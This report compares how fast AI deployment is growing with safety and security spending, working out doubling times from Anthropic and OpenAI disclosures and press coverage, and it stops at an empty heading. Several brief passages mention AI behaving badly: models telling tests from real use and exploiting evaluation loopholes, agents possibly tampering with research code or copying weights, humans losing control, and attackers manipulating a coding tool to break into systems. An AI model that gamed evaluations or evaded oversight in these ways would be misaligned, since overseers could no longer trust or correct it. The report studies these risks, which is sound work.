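# AI deployment speed and the growth of safety and security spending

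## What has to keep pace with what

Safety and security spending on artificial intelligence (AI) is the money, staff time and computing capacity that companies, governments and charities devote to keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and to protecting computer systems from theft, tampering and AI-assisted attack. Deployment means putting AI systems to real use. Spending and deployment can grow at different rates. Worry about a gap between them centres on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In their introduction to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on the field, co-chairs Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault described "a field that is scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt". Whether safety and security spending is also falling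 behind depends a good deal on what one counts as spending and as deployment.

### Deployment, its level and its speed

Most people encounter deployed AI as a public chatbot. Businesses also deploy AI when they build a model into their customer service or use it for programming. A third, less visible kind is internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is past development and already performs tasks and generates value, but only for its maker. Developers often run these systems with fewer safeguards than customers get, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let them read private code or launch training runs. Outsiders see little of this, since internal use produces no user reports or press reviews.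 *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies building them.

In this report, deployment includes a developer's internal use of its own models. Legal definitions of deployment vary. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a transparency law for frontier developers, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. The law still requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Including internal use affects how much deployment is counted, because Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent less than a third of its computing bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing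 shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The rest went mostly to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

The level of deployment is how much AI is used at a given moment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts it at at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week. Deployment speed is how fast use grows, stated as growth per year or as a doubling time, which is how long use takes to double at its current growth rate.

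Deployment can be high but growing slowly, and some indicators reach a ceiling while real use keeps rising. Stanford HAI reports that 88 percent of organisations have adopted AI, a figure that cannot double. It also reports that deployment of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, remains in single digits across nearly all business functions. A firm that asks a chatbot one question a week and a firm that runs agents around the clock both count as adopters. An analyst who tracked only adoption could conclude that deployment had almost stopped in a year when the amount of work AI did multiplied.

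### Safety spending and security spending

Safety spending pays for work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Research is the best-known part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists risk assessment first, which includes evaluating systems and estimating the risk that people lose control of them. It then covers methods for specifying what a system is for, building it accordingly and verifying the result. Safety spending also pays for running safeguards day to day, such as automated classifiers that screen requests and block dangerous ones.

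One of the two jobs of security spending is to protect the AI systems themselves. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine its outputs. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In its filing to go public, Anthropic warned that such thieves might be nation-states or its own employees, and that some might apply for jobs under a false identity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

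The other job is to protect everyone else's systems from attackers who use AI. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its programming tool, Claude Code, to attempt break-ins at roughly 30 targets. A few of the attempts succeeded. The banks, hospitals and ministries that own the networks pay for most of this protection, so that spending will not appear in a developer's accounts.

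Safety research is harder to separate from capability research, the work that makes models more able. Safety research can advance capability as a side effect, as the economist Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, and outsiders have difficulty telling the two apart. A developer that wanted to report a large safety budget could therefore count some capability research as safety research.

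### Four questions inside one

The question "Can spending scale?" combines four questions, and a yes to one does not settle the next. They are whether the money exists, whether anyone can spend it, whether it buys protection, and whether the protection arrives in time.

The richest developers look well placed financially. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's filing, counts $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. Much of that money is already committed. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal count of $475 billion in agreements for computing capacity over the next decade, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which includes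 agreements that still depend on conditions. These figures cover one company and don't show how well funded university laboratories or government testing institutes are.

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can put to use within a given time. It depends on trained people and on compute, the computing capacity used to train, test and run models. Compute is scarce even for those who can pay. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has, and it links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A safety team that gets a larger budget this month may therefore have to take chips from customers or from capability research, and Gan's model centres on that choice.

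Completed safety work can still protect less than expected. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If so, a test that costs as much as it did two years ago now yields weaker evidence. Additional safety spending may also bring diminishing returns. Gan assumes that doubling safety compute from 5 to 10 percent of a developer's total speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth, but that figure follows from the shape of a curve he chose, and nobody has measured it.

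The timing of safety spending can matter as much as the amount. Gan takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI advances at full speed for 18 months with a 75 percent chance that humans lose control of it. Raising the safety share of compute from 5 to about 15 percent throughout, by taking compute from customers, cuts that chance to 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early, with the same total loss to customers, cuts it to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early lowers the risk in every later month. These percentages depend on the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. The ordering is easier to believe than the exact numbers, because a safeguard that arrives after the model it was meant for leaves that model unprotected in the meantime.

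### Why fast deployment pulls both ways

Rapid deployment brings in revenue that could fund protection. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers rose to only about 2.3 times its earlier level. Tom's Hardware calculates that the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, up from 12. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on the document's accuracy. The Indian Express reports that the company still made an operating loss of $693 million after research and other costs. Safety spending has to compete with research, chips and sales staff for the same money.

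Rapid deployment also creates more risks to protect against. The longer a model is in use, the more chances there are for people to misuse it or for it to act against its developers' intentions. Gan calls this component of danger state risk. Anthropic concedes in its filing, as quoted by The New Republic, that some of what a model can do comes to light only after release. Documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Wider reporting may explain part of the rise.

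Faster deployment also leaves less time for testing. CBS News reports that Anthropic acknowledged new models could come too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Competition discourages waiting, and Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow development on its own and wants the whole industry to move together. Even so, The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

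Revenue and exposure do not always come from the same use. A paying customer brings both, while a free user adds exposure and a serving cost. Internal deployment adds exposure, often with weaker safeguards, and brings in no revenue directly. A developer that moved its best models to internal research could therefore increase the risk it has to manage without matching growth in sales. But developers also learn from use. Gan supposes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and gives the example of what a laboratory learns from studying its deployed models.

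### Spending per unit of deployment

A simple ratio puts the two sides together. Let S(t) be safety and security spending at time t, and D(t) the chosen measure of use. Spending per unit of deployment is

c(t) = S(t)/D(t).

If spending doubles every T_S months and use every T_D months, then S(t) = S(0) × 2^(t/T_S) and D(t) = D(0) × 2^(t/T_D). Dividing one by the other gives

c(t) = c(0) × 2^(t/T_S − t/T_D).

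The ratio holds steady when the doubling times are equal and falls when use doubles faster than spending.

Suppose use doubles every 6 months and spending every 12. After 24 months, use has doubled four times and is 16 times larger, while spending has doubled twice and is 4 times larger. The exponent is 24/12 − 24/6 = −2, so the ratio of spending to use is a quarter of what it was. A developer that began by spending $10 million a month on one billion tasks, or one cent a task, would now spend $40 million a month on 16 billion tasks, or a quarter of a cent a task. To stay at one cent, it would have to spend $160 million a month.

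The formula assumes steady doubling times, which real growth rarely keeps for long, and it does not show whether c(0) was adequate. Its result also depends on how use is measured. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If a developer with the same figures had spent a constant share of its compute budget on safety, its safety spending per dollar of compute would have stayed the same, while its safety spending per dollar of revenue would have fallen by about four fifths.

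Protection doesn't necessarily fall when the ratio does, because one research result can protect every user. A training method that stops a model from helping to build a weapon costs the same to discover whether a million people use the model or a billion. Gan therefore treats safety knowledge as a stock that scales down all later danger. Every 0.69 units (the natural logarithm of 2) added to the stock halves the danger. In his baseline, the stock grows by about 0.086 units a month, enough to halve the danger every eight months.

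If the chance of harm per task fell at that pace in the example above, it would halve three times in 24 months, to an eighth of its starting level, even though spending per task would drop to a quarter. Each user would be much safer, but there would be 16 times as many tasks, so the expected number of harms would double. Keeping that number level would require the chance of harm per task to halve every six months. This is only an illustration, because Gan's model has no term for the number of tasks, and he set the pace of learning to match a judgement about what a year's pause would achieve.

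The argument is weaker when safety knowledge becomes outdated. Gan's baseline assumes that old safety results work just as well on stronger models, but the testing problems that Bengio and colleagues describe are a reason to doubt this. The argument is weaker still for protections that someone has to provide for each use, such as monitoring. If the monitoring budget grows more slowly than use, more use goes unmonitored.

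## Measuring how fast AI is being deployed

The number of weekly ChatGPT users grew by half between October 2025 and September 2026, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold over almost the same period. Anyone judging whether safety and security spending is keeping pace with deployment has to decide whether growth in users or growth in revenue matters more.

Doubling times put these unlike indicators on one scale. If an indicator rises from x₀ to x₁ in t months, and grows by a steady percentage in between, its doubling time is

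T = t × ln 2 / ln(x₁/x₀),

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. A tenfold rise in a year, for example, gives 12 × 0.693 / 2.303, or 3.6 months.

### Weekly users

A weekly user is someone who uses a service at least once in a given week. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the weekly user figures that OpenAI has disclosed for ChatGPT. They rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, more than 900 million in February 2026 and 1.2 billion in the autumn. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* dates the last figure to late September. Growth from 800 million to 1.2 billion in just under 12 months implies a doubling time of about 20 months (12 × 0.693 / 0.405).

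Growth used to be much faster. The number of users doubled three times in the 23 months between November 2023 and October 2025, or once every 7.7 months. Growth then slowed for most of a year and picked up in late summer. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product at OpenAI, said ChatGPT added about 100 million weekly users in each of two successive 30-day periods during that pickup. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that on December 2 the company again gave the number as more than 1.2 billion. If the true number had stayed at 1.2 billion since September, the doubling time measured from October 2025 would be about 24 months. But OpenAI announces round minimums, so a doubling time calculated over a few months mostly reflects when the company chose to announce a milestone.

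The number of weekly users measures how many people a system reaches, but not how much each person does with it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), an analysis of individual plans, found that people use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks over time, so total use grew faster than the number of users. The number of paying users, who probably use it more heavily, also grew faster than the number of weekly users. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users in February 2026, and more than 100 million in total in December. These figures give a doubling time of about 13 months (10 × 0.693 / 0.528).

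OpenAI reported all these counts itself, and they cover one product. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, according to Mediasat. The app for Google's Gemini models passed one billion monthly users in August, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Adding these numbers would count many people twice, and a service's monthly figure is always at least as large as its weekly one.

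### Firms that use AI

In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of American businesses that said they use AI rose from about 18 percent to about 22 percent in eight months. At that growth rate, the share would double in about 28 months (8 × ln 2 / ln(22/18)). Most other deployment figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them.

The estimated doubling time is sensitive to small errors because the share moved by only four percentage points. If the true shares were 18.4 and 21.6 percent, the doubling time would be 35 months, compared with 23 months if they were 17.6 and 22.4 percent. The share can also double only twice more, from 22 percent to 88 percent.

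The Census share is far below the 88 percent of organisations that Stanford HAI reports. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in who answers and what counts as use. The Census figure covers all American businesses, including many small shops and contractors, while surveys of organisations tend to reach larger ones. An analyst who compared an early Census figure with a later Stanford HAI figure would therefore greatly overstate the growth in AI use.

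The share of firms scaling agents should be more informative about how much work AI does, but it depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. A company that is scaling agents only in software development would say yes if asked whether it was scaling them anywhere, but no for every other department if asked about each one. Stanford HAI's single-digit result for agents is by department. It is also a range rather than a single value, so it can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Firms also decide for themselves what counts as "scaling", which can mean ten agents or ten thousand.

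Suppliers' records offer a partial substitute. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that among customers worth at least $100,000 a year to Anthropic, the share using both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications rose from around 30 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to more than 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a doubling time of about a year. This rise shows AI spreading into more parts of firms that already buy a lot of it, but the figures don't separate agents from other uses.

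### Developers' revenue

Revenue gives heavy users more weight than light ones. Anthropic's revenue is the best documented deployment indicator because it appears in the company's registration statement. First-half revenue rose from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $16.29 billion in 2026, a doubling time of 3.1 months (12 × ln 2 / ln(16.29/1.16)).

The company later added figures for its third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives revenue of $16.956 billion for July to September 2026, up from $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier. These interim figures are unaudited. Revenue still doubled every 3.3 months on average since the same quarter of 2025, but growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue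 rose by about 47 percent, after rising by about 144 percent the quarter before. The doubling time lengthened from 2.3 months to 5.4 months (3 × 0.693 / 0.383).

Growth that quarter was slow compared with Anthropic's longer record. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its revenue had grown more than tenfold a year for three years, which implies a doubling time of at most 3.6 months. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Claude models compared less well with their rivals, and he mentions claims that use dips seasonally in the third quarter. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth.

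Evidence on the fourth quarter so far comes from run rates. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, typically the latest month's multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's run rate reached $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and Sacra estimates $80 billion at the end of October. That gives a doubling time of 3 × 0.693 / 0.208, or about 10 months, which doesn't suggest a recovery. But the two figures come from different sources, and one is an outsider's estimate, so they are weaker evidence than the quarterly accounts.

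A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so it can differ widely from the revenue a company has already earned. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but the company booked only $4.59 billion that year, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Both numbers can be right, because sales were far higher in December than in January. A doubling time can be calculated from either measure, as long as the start and end figures use the same one. The run rate grew about sevenfold from the end of 2025 to the end of July 2026, when it reached $65 billion, which means it doubled every 2.5 months. Comparing that $65 billion with the $4.59 billion of booked revenue would wrongly give a doubling time of 1.8 months.

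OpenAI has published less about its revenue. Co-founder Greg Brockman said in a message cited by Axios that the company's annual run rate was $40 billion in August, and Mediasat reports that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put revenue at $10 billion a quarter. The two figures agree, since $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year, but they don't establish how fast OpenAI is growing. Axios warns that OpenAI and Anthropic may not measure revenue the same way.

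### Large customers

The number of customers who each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous 12 months rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later, doubling about every 3.3 months on average. These businesses are the most likely to have built AI into their daily work, so the count measures serious commercial use better than adoption surveys do.

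The count reflects growth in existing customers' spending as much as the arrival of new customers. A firm that spent $60,000 one year and $110,000 the next was a customer in both years but entered the count only in the second. Many firms did something similar. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers now spend roughly nine times what they spent a year ago. At that rate, spending would double every 3.8 months even with no new customers.

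The count also gives the same weight to a firm that spends $100,000 as to one that spends $1 billion, and it would not change if an existing large customer doubled its use. About 250 customers brought in at least $10 million each. Five customers supplied roughly a quarter of the $33.24 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each on average, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

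### Compute spent on serving customers

Every answer and agent step takes computation, so the compute a developer uses to serve customers should track how much work its models do more closely than user numbers or revenue do. Developers publish what they spend on this compute but not how much they use. Anthropic spent $1.02 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2025 and $2.38 billion a year later, according to Tom's Hardware. That is a doubling time of 9.8 months (12 × ln 2 / ln(2.38/1.02)), about three times as long as that of revenue over the same period.

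The amount of work done probably grew faster than this cost, because better software and newer chips let a developer serve more requests for each dollar. The figure also leaves out free users. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, up from at most $119 million. Adding those upper estimates to both years shortens the doubling time to about 8.5 months.

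Anthropic's total compute bill grew even faster, because it includes training, research and internal use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the bill in the second quarter of 2026 was four times its level a year earlier, equivalent to doubling every six months. The total is too broad to be a good guide to deployment, since a large training run can raise it even if use of Claude hasn't grown.

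In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. Part of the increase in its compute spending therefore came from higher prices rather than more computation. Counting tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, would avoid this problem, but it is also an imperfect measure because a stronger model may finish a task in fewer tokens.

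### Agents at work inside developers

Anthropic has counted about 30,000 agents working at the same time on its main internal platform. That is nearly six agents for each of the roughly 5,300 employees the company had at the end of September 2026.

The figure of 30,000 counts how many of Anthropic's agents run at once, so it doesn't measure how much work they do. An average of 30,000 throughout the day would amount to 720,000 agent-hours, but the total could be far smaller if 30,000 were a peak that lasted an hour. The count also leaves out agents on other internal platforms and doesn't distinguish agents that read documents from those that can change production code. The most important limitation is that a doubling time can't be calculated from a single measurement.

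Code output is an indirect measure of how fast internal use of AI has grown. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express. That share can't rise much further, so the amount of code per person is a more useful measure. The average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Counting about 25.5 months from the middle of 2024 to the middle of that quarter, the average doubling time is 4.6 months (25.5 × ln 2 / ln 45).

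Code output per engineer is a rough guide at best, because 45 times as much code is not 45 times as much useful work, and some of the increase may have come from engineers changing how they write and submit code. But Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170 percent in a year, so its total code output rose faster than its output per engineer. Rijo reports that in its amended filing Anthropic expects it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A company that expects this is using its models heavily in its own research, regardless of its sales figures.

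### The length of task that agents are trusted with

Ten agents that each work for five minutes under supervision pose a different problem from one agent that works alone overnight, and task length is meant to capture that difference. Researchers can test how long a task a model can complete, but people may trust it with much shorter tasks than that, or with longer ones. A measure of deployment should therefore use the length of the tasks people actually hand over.

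Public evidence on how fast AI is being deployed consists mostly of single cases. According to Sacra, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological datasets over 21 hours, using 210 million tokens. If every agent ran for the whole period, that was nearly 20,000 hours of agent work. The case shows that a developer was willing to run a large group of agents for that long, but not how common such runs are, how often a person checked on this one, or whether typical tasks are getting longer.

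Some new products have no task length. OpenAI's dots, personal agents introduced in September 2026, stay on permanently and act without a prompt. Mediasat reports that a dot can watch a user's email and calendar, browse websites on its own remote computer and sign in to accounts with the user's permission. The user has to confirm every payment. For an agent like this, the time it can act before a person must approve something is a better measure than task length. A dot that needs approval only for purchases has a short interval for payments and a long one for other actions.

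In December OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month plan worldwide and turned them on by default for enterprise customers. The number of agents at work could therefore rise steeply over the winter even if the number of weekly users stayed the same.

### The doubling times side by side

The table lists the main measurements. They cover different intervals, and a doubling time calculated from one quarter of data is much less reliable than one calculated from a year.

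| Indicator | Readings | Months | Doubling time | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | about 18% to 22% | 8 | about 28 months | Census Bureau survey |
| ChatGPT weekly users | 800 million to 1.2 billion, Oct 2025 to Sept 2026 | 12 | about 20 months | OpenAI's own count, via IT之家 |
| ChatGPT paying users | over 59 million to over 100 million, Feb to Dec 2026 | 10 | about 13 months | OpenAI's own count, via IT之家 |
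| Anthropic run rate | $65 billion to $80 billion, July to Oct 2026 | 3 | about 10 months | Press report via Axios; estimate by Sacra |
| Cost of serving Anthropic's paying customers | $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion, first halves of 2025 and 2026 | 12 | 9.8 months | Company filing, via Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic revenue, latest quarter | $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, second to third quarter of 2026 | 3 | 5.4 months | Company filing, unaudited, via Rijo |
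| Code per Anthropic engineer | 45-fold rise, 2024 to third quarter of 2026 | about 25 | 4.6 months | Company filing, via Mint |
| Anthropic customers worth $100,000 or more a year | over 950 to over 11,900, Sept 2025 to Sept 2026 | 12 | 3.3 months | Company filing, via Financial Express |
| Anthropic revenue, half-year | $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion, first halves of 2025 and 2026 | 12 | 3.1 months | Company filing, via Tom's Hardware |
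| Agents on Anthropic's main internal platform | about 30,000 at one time | one reading | unknown | Anthropic's own count |

Most of the fast rows describe Anthropic, which has published detailed accounts and has also grown unusually quickly. Some of this growth may have come from customers switching from other developers, which does not increase the total amount of AI in use. The fast rows therefore probably overstate how quickly AI is being deployed across the industry.

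### Why the indicators differ so widely

Most of the spread comes from the difference between breadth, meaning how many people or firms use AI, and depth, meaning how much each of them uses it. According to Sacra, fewer than 12,000 large customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74 percent, of Anthropic's revenue over 12 months, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, an average of about $230 each. Anthropic could lose half of its small customers and still report strong growth if the large ones kept spending more. The number of users and the share of firms using AI measure only breadth, so they leave out most of what has changed.

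Agents have made depth of use less dependent on people. A person can type only so many questions into a chatbot in a day, but can start several agents that each call the model hundreds of times. Customers who pay by usage rather than a fixed subscription supplied 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Much of its revenue can therefore grow as long as customers find more work for the models.

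Falling prices make revenue an unreliable guide to how much work AI does. Price cuts in new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Adding that sum back would raise growth for the quarter from 47 to 52 percent and shorten the doubling time from 5.4 to 5.0 months. Later cuts may matter more. Anthropic claims that a task costs about 40 percent less with Opus 5.5, released in September, than with Opus 5. At that price, a customer with a fixed budget can buy 1.67 times as many tasks without changing Anthropic's revenue.

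A change in what an organisation counts can create apparent growth or hide real growth. If a survey stopped asking whether firms use AI to make their products and began asking whether they use it for anything, the share would jump even if no firm changed its behaviour. The two Census readings above can be compared because they come from the same question. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google can't be used to calculate a growth rate. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI did not give the source of the Google figure, the period or the countries covered, and each question that triggers a web search counts separately.

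A shortage of compute holds some indicators down. Anthropic cannot meet all the demand for its models, so its figures reflect how much use it could serve rather than how much people wanted. A slow quarter could mean weaker demand or a shortage of chips, and use could jump when new capacity arrives even if demand hasn't changed. This is a particular problem for safety planning, because a developer that has sized its monitoring to current use may face a sudden increase within weeks of a new data centre opening.

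Almost none of these figures include frontier developers' internal use of AI. Anthropic's 30,000 agents and its code statistics give a partial view of it, but no public data series tracks it over time at any frontier developer.

### Choosing the indicator that fits the risk

The right indicator for a given risk is the one whose doubling would double the opportunities for harm, if nothing else changed.

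For mass misuse, such as fraud or harassment by large numbers of ordinary people, the relevant measure is the number of users, because each new user might misuse the system. The doubling time of about 20 months for ChatGPT users is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out people who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer. Sacra notes that independent American providers already sell access to Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

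Misuse by organised groups needs to be measured by volume, such as usage or revenue, because a few accounts can do a great deal and would barely show up in a count of users. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. On nine-month revenue of $33.24 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Mint's report on the filing suggests that these customers include rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers.

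For the risk that agents will take actions nobody authorised, the best measure of deployment is agent activity, meaning the hours that agents spend working with access to tools. One company that left a thousand agents running overnight with access to its payment systems would add a good deal to this risk, while a million more people asking a chatbot for recipes would add nothing. An ideal measure would give extra weight to agents with wide permissions and to those that work for a long time between human checks, but developers don't publish one. The nearest substitutes are Anthropic's revenue, most of which depends on usage, and the amount of code its engineers produce. These have recently doubled every three to five and a half months. Until better data appear, plans for monitoring agents should assume that agent activity doubles within months, and should treat the 20-month doubling time of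 the user count as irrelevant to this risk.

Measuring dependence on AI requires two indicators. If a widely used model failed or turned out to have a dangerous flaw, the share of firms using AI would suggest how many were affected, and the number of large customers would suggest how many could not continue some of their work without it. Booked revenue is the right measure of a developer's ability to pay for protection, because a run rate includes money that the company has not yet earned.

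Risks inside developers, such as an agent tampering with research code or copying model weights, depend on internal agents and hardly at all on customers. Anthropic's count of 30,000 is the only direct figure for internal agents, and there is no earlier or later count to compare it with. If the company repeated the count a few months later using the same method, outsiders could calculate a doubling time for internal deployment, which is the kind they currently see least.

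## Counting what is spent on safety and security

Anthropic's safety research used roughly $356 million worth of compute in the first half of 2026. This estimate multiplies a share published by Anthropic by a compute bill that Tom's Hardware worked out from the company's accounts. Still, it covers money already spent over a known period, unlike most other sums cited as AI safety funding. Many of those are promises, cover several years, or also pay for medical research.

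Money for safety and security work comes mainly from frontier developers, philanthropies, governments, and investors in firms that sell AI security. Each reports its spending differently. Developers tend to include safety costs in a larger research budget. Philanthropies announce plans and list grants, governments publish budgets and later accounts of what they spent, and investors announce how much they put into a company. Adding these numbers together without adjustment would mix planned spending with actual payments.

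### Promised, awarded and spent

A funder promises money when it announces a plan, and awards it when it commits a definite sum to a named recipient. The money is spent when someone uses it to pay a researcher, rent a chip or secure a building. Suppose a foundation announces $100 million in March, and by the end of December it has signed $30 million of grants and its grantees have spent $8 million. All three figures are accurate, but only the $8 million has paid for any work.

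Mixing promises with actual spending distorts growth rates most. If the same foundation's grantees had spent $5 million the year before, their spending would have risen by 60 percent, to $8 million. Comparing that $5 million with the new $100 million promise would show a twentyfold increase instead. Use of AI has recently doubled within months on several measures, so an error of that size could make safety and security spending appear to outpace AI use when it is actually falling behind.

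A usable count records money spent in a given year, at the point where somebody does the work. Promises and awards are worth recording separately because they help predict later spending.

### How Anthropic accounts for its compute

Tom's Hardware describes three main costs in Anthropic's filing, and safety isn't one of them. Cost of revenue is the compute that produces answers for paying customers. Research and development (R&D) is mostly compute for training and research, and includes the company's internal use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud platforms and other partners take for reselling Claude.

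Compute is part of all three, because Anthropic manages it as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The same chips could serve customers in the afternoon and run a safety test at night. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving, so nobody can work out its safety spending from the filing alone.

Tom's Hardware calculated its R&D figure by subtraction. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and an estimated $640 million at most went to free access, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

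Anthropic also recognises these costs as capacity becomes available, and its capacity did not vary with demand during the period. The dollar figure therefore covers all the compute Anthropic had, including any that sat idle. A project that used 6 percent of the busy chips would account for slightly less than 6 percent of the bill.

### The 6 percent disclosure

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post proposing that frontier developers measure how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate compute. For a first measurement of compute allocation, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20.

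Safety work here means research such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Alignment researchers try to make models behave as people intend, and interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings.

To calculate such a share, a developer has to label each use of compute as safety or capability, but plenty of work is both. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something harmful and also makes it a better product. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability. Anthropic calls its figures conservative because this rule leaves out some work that makes models safer.

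Even with the tie rule, the 6 percent figure could overstate safety. If Anthropic labels each project by its main purpose, a project that is 60 percent safety and 40 percent capability would count entirely as safety. The figure would then undercount the safety work in evenly balanced projects and overcount it in projects that lean towards safety. Which effect is larger depends on how much compute each kind of project uses.

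Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a standard definition that, like Anthropic's rule, errs toward counting work as capability. They want to limit the compute that companies use to improve capability and expect companies to relabel work to escape the limit, so they would rather count harmless work as capability than miss real capability work. A regulator that adopted their definition would probably report a lower safety share than a company that chose its own.

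Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for limiting capability research, but it would be a mistake when counting safety spending. Anthropic has cautioned, according to Infobae, that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models. Twenty people studying why a model gave a deceptive answer might use few chips but cost a lot in salaries. So safety could take 6 percent of R&D compute and a much larger share of research staff.

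Accounts also differ on what safety work the figure covers. In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls it "safety monitoring", which suggests checking systems as they run rather than doing research on them. Soni reports that Anthropic screens every action of its internal research agents before they carry it out, and that in August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Infobae's list of research fields fits the 6 percent better than Ghaffary's phrase, so the figure may leave out much of the compute used for monitoring.

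A single week is a small sample. If Anthropic had started a large training run on July 13, the safety share would have fallen that week even if safety researchers used as many chips as before. Soni reports that the company will publish its measures regularly. A second measurement with the same labels would show whether the share is rising.

The share is also the company's own estimate. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that developers regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would check that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and would look for compute that the company hasn't shown them. The second check matters because hidden capability work would make the total look too small and the safety share too large. Anthropic plans to let outside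 evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like these.

### What the 12 percent means

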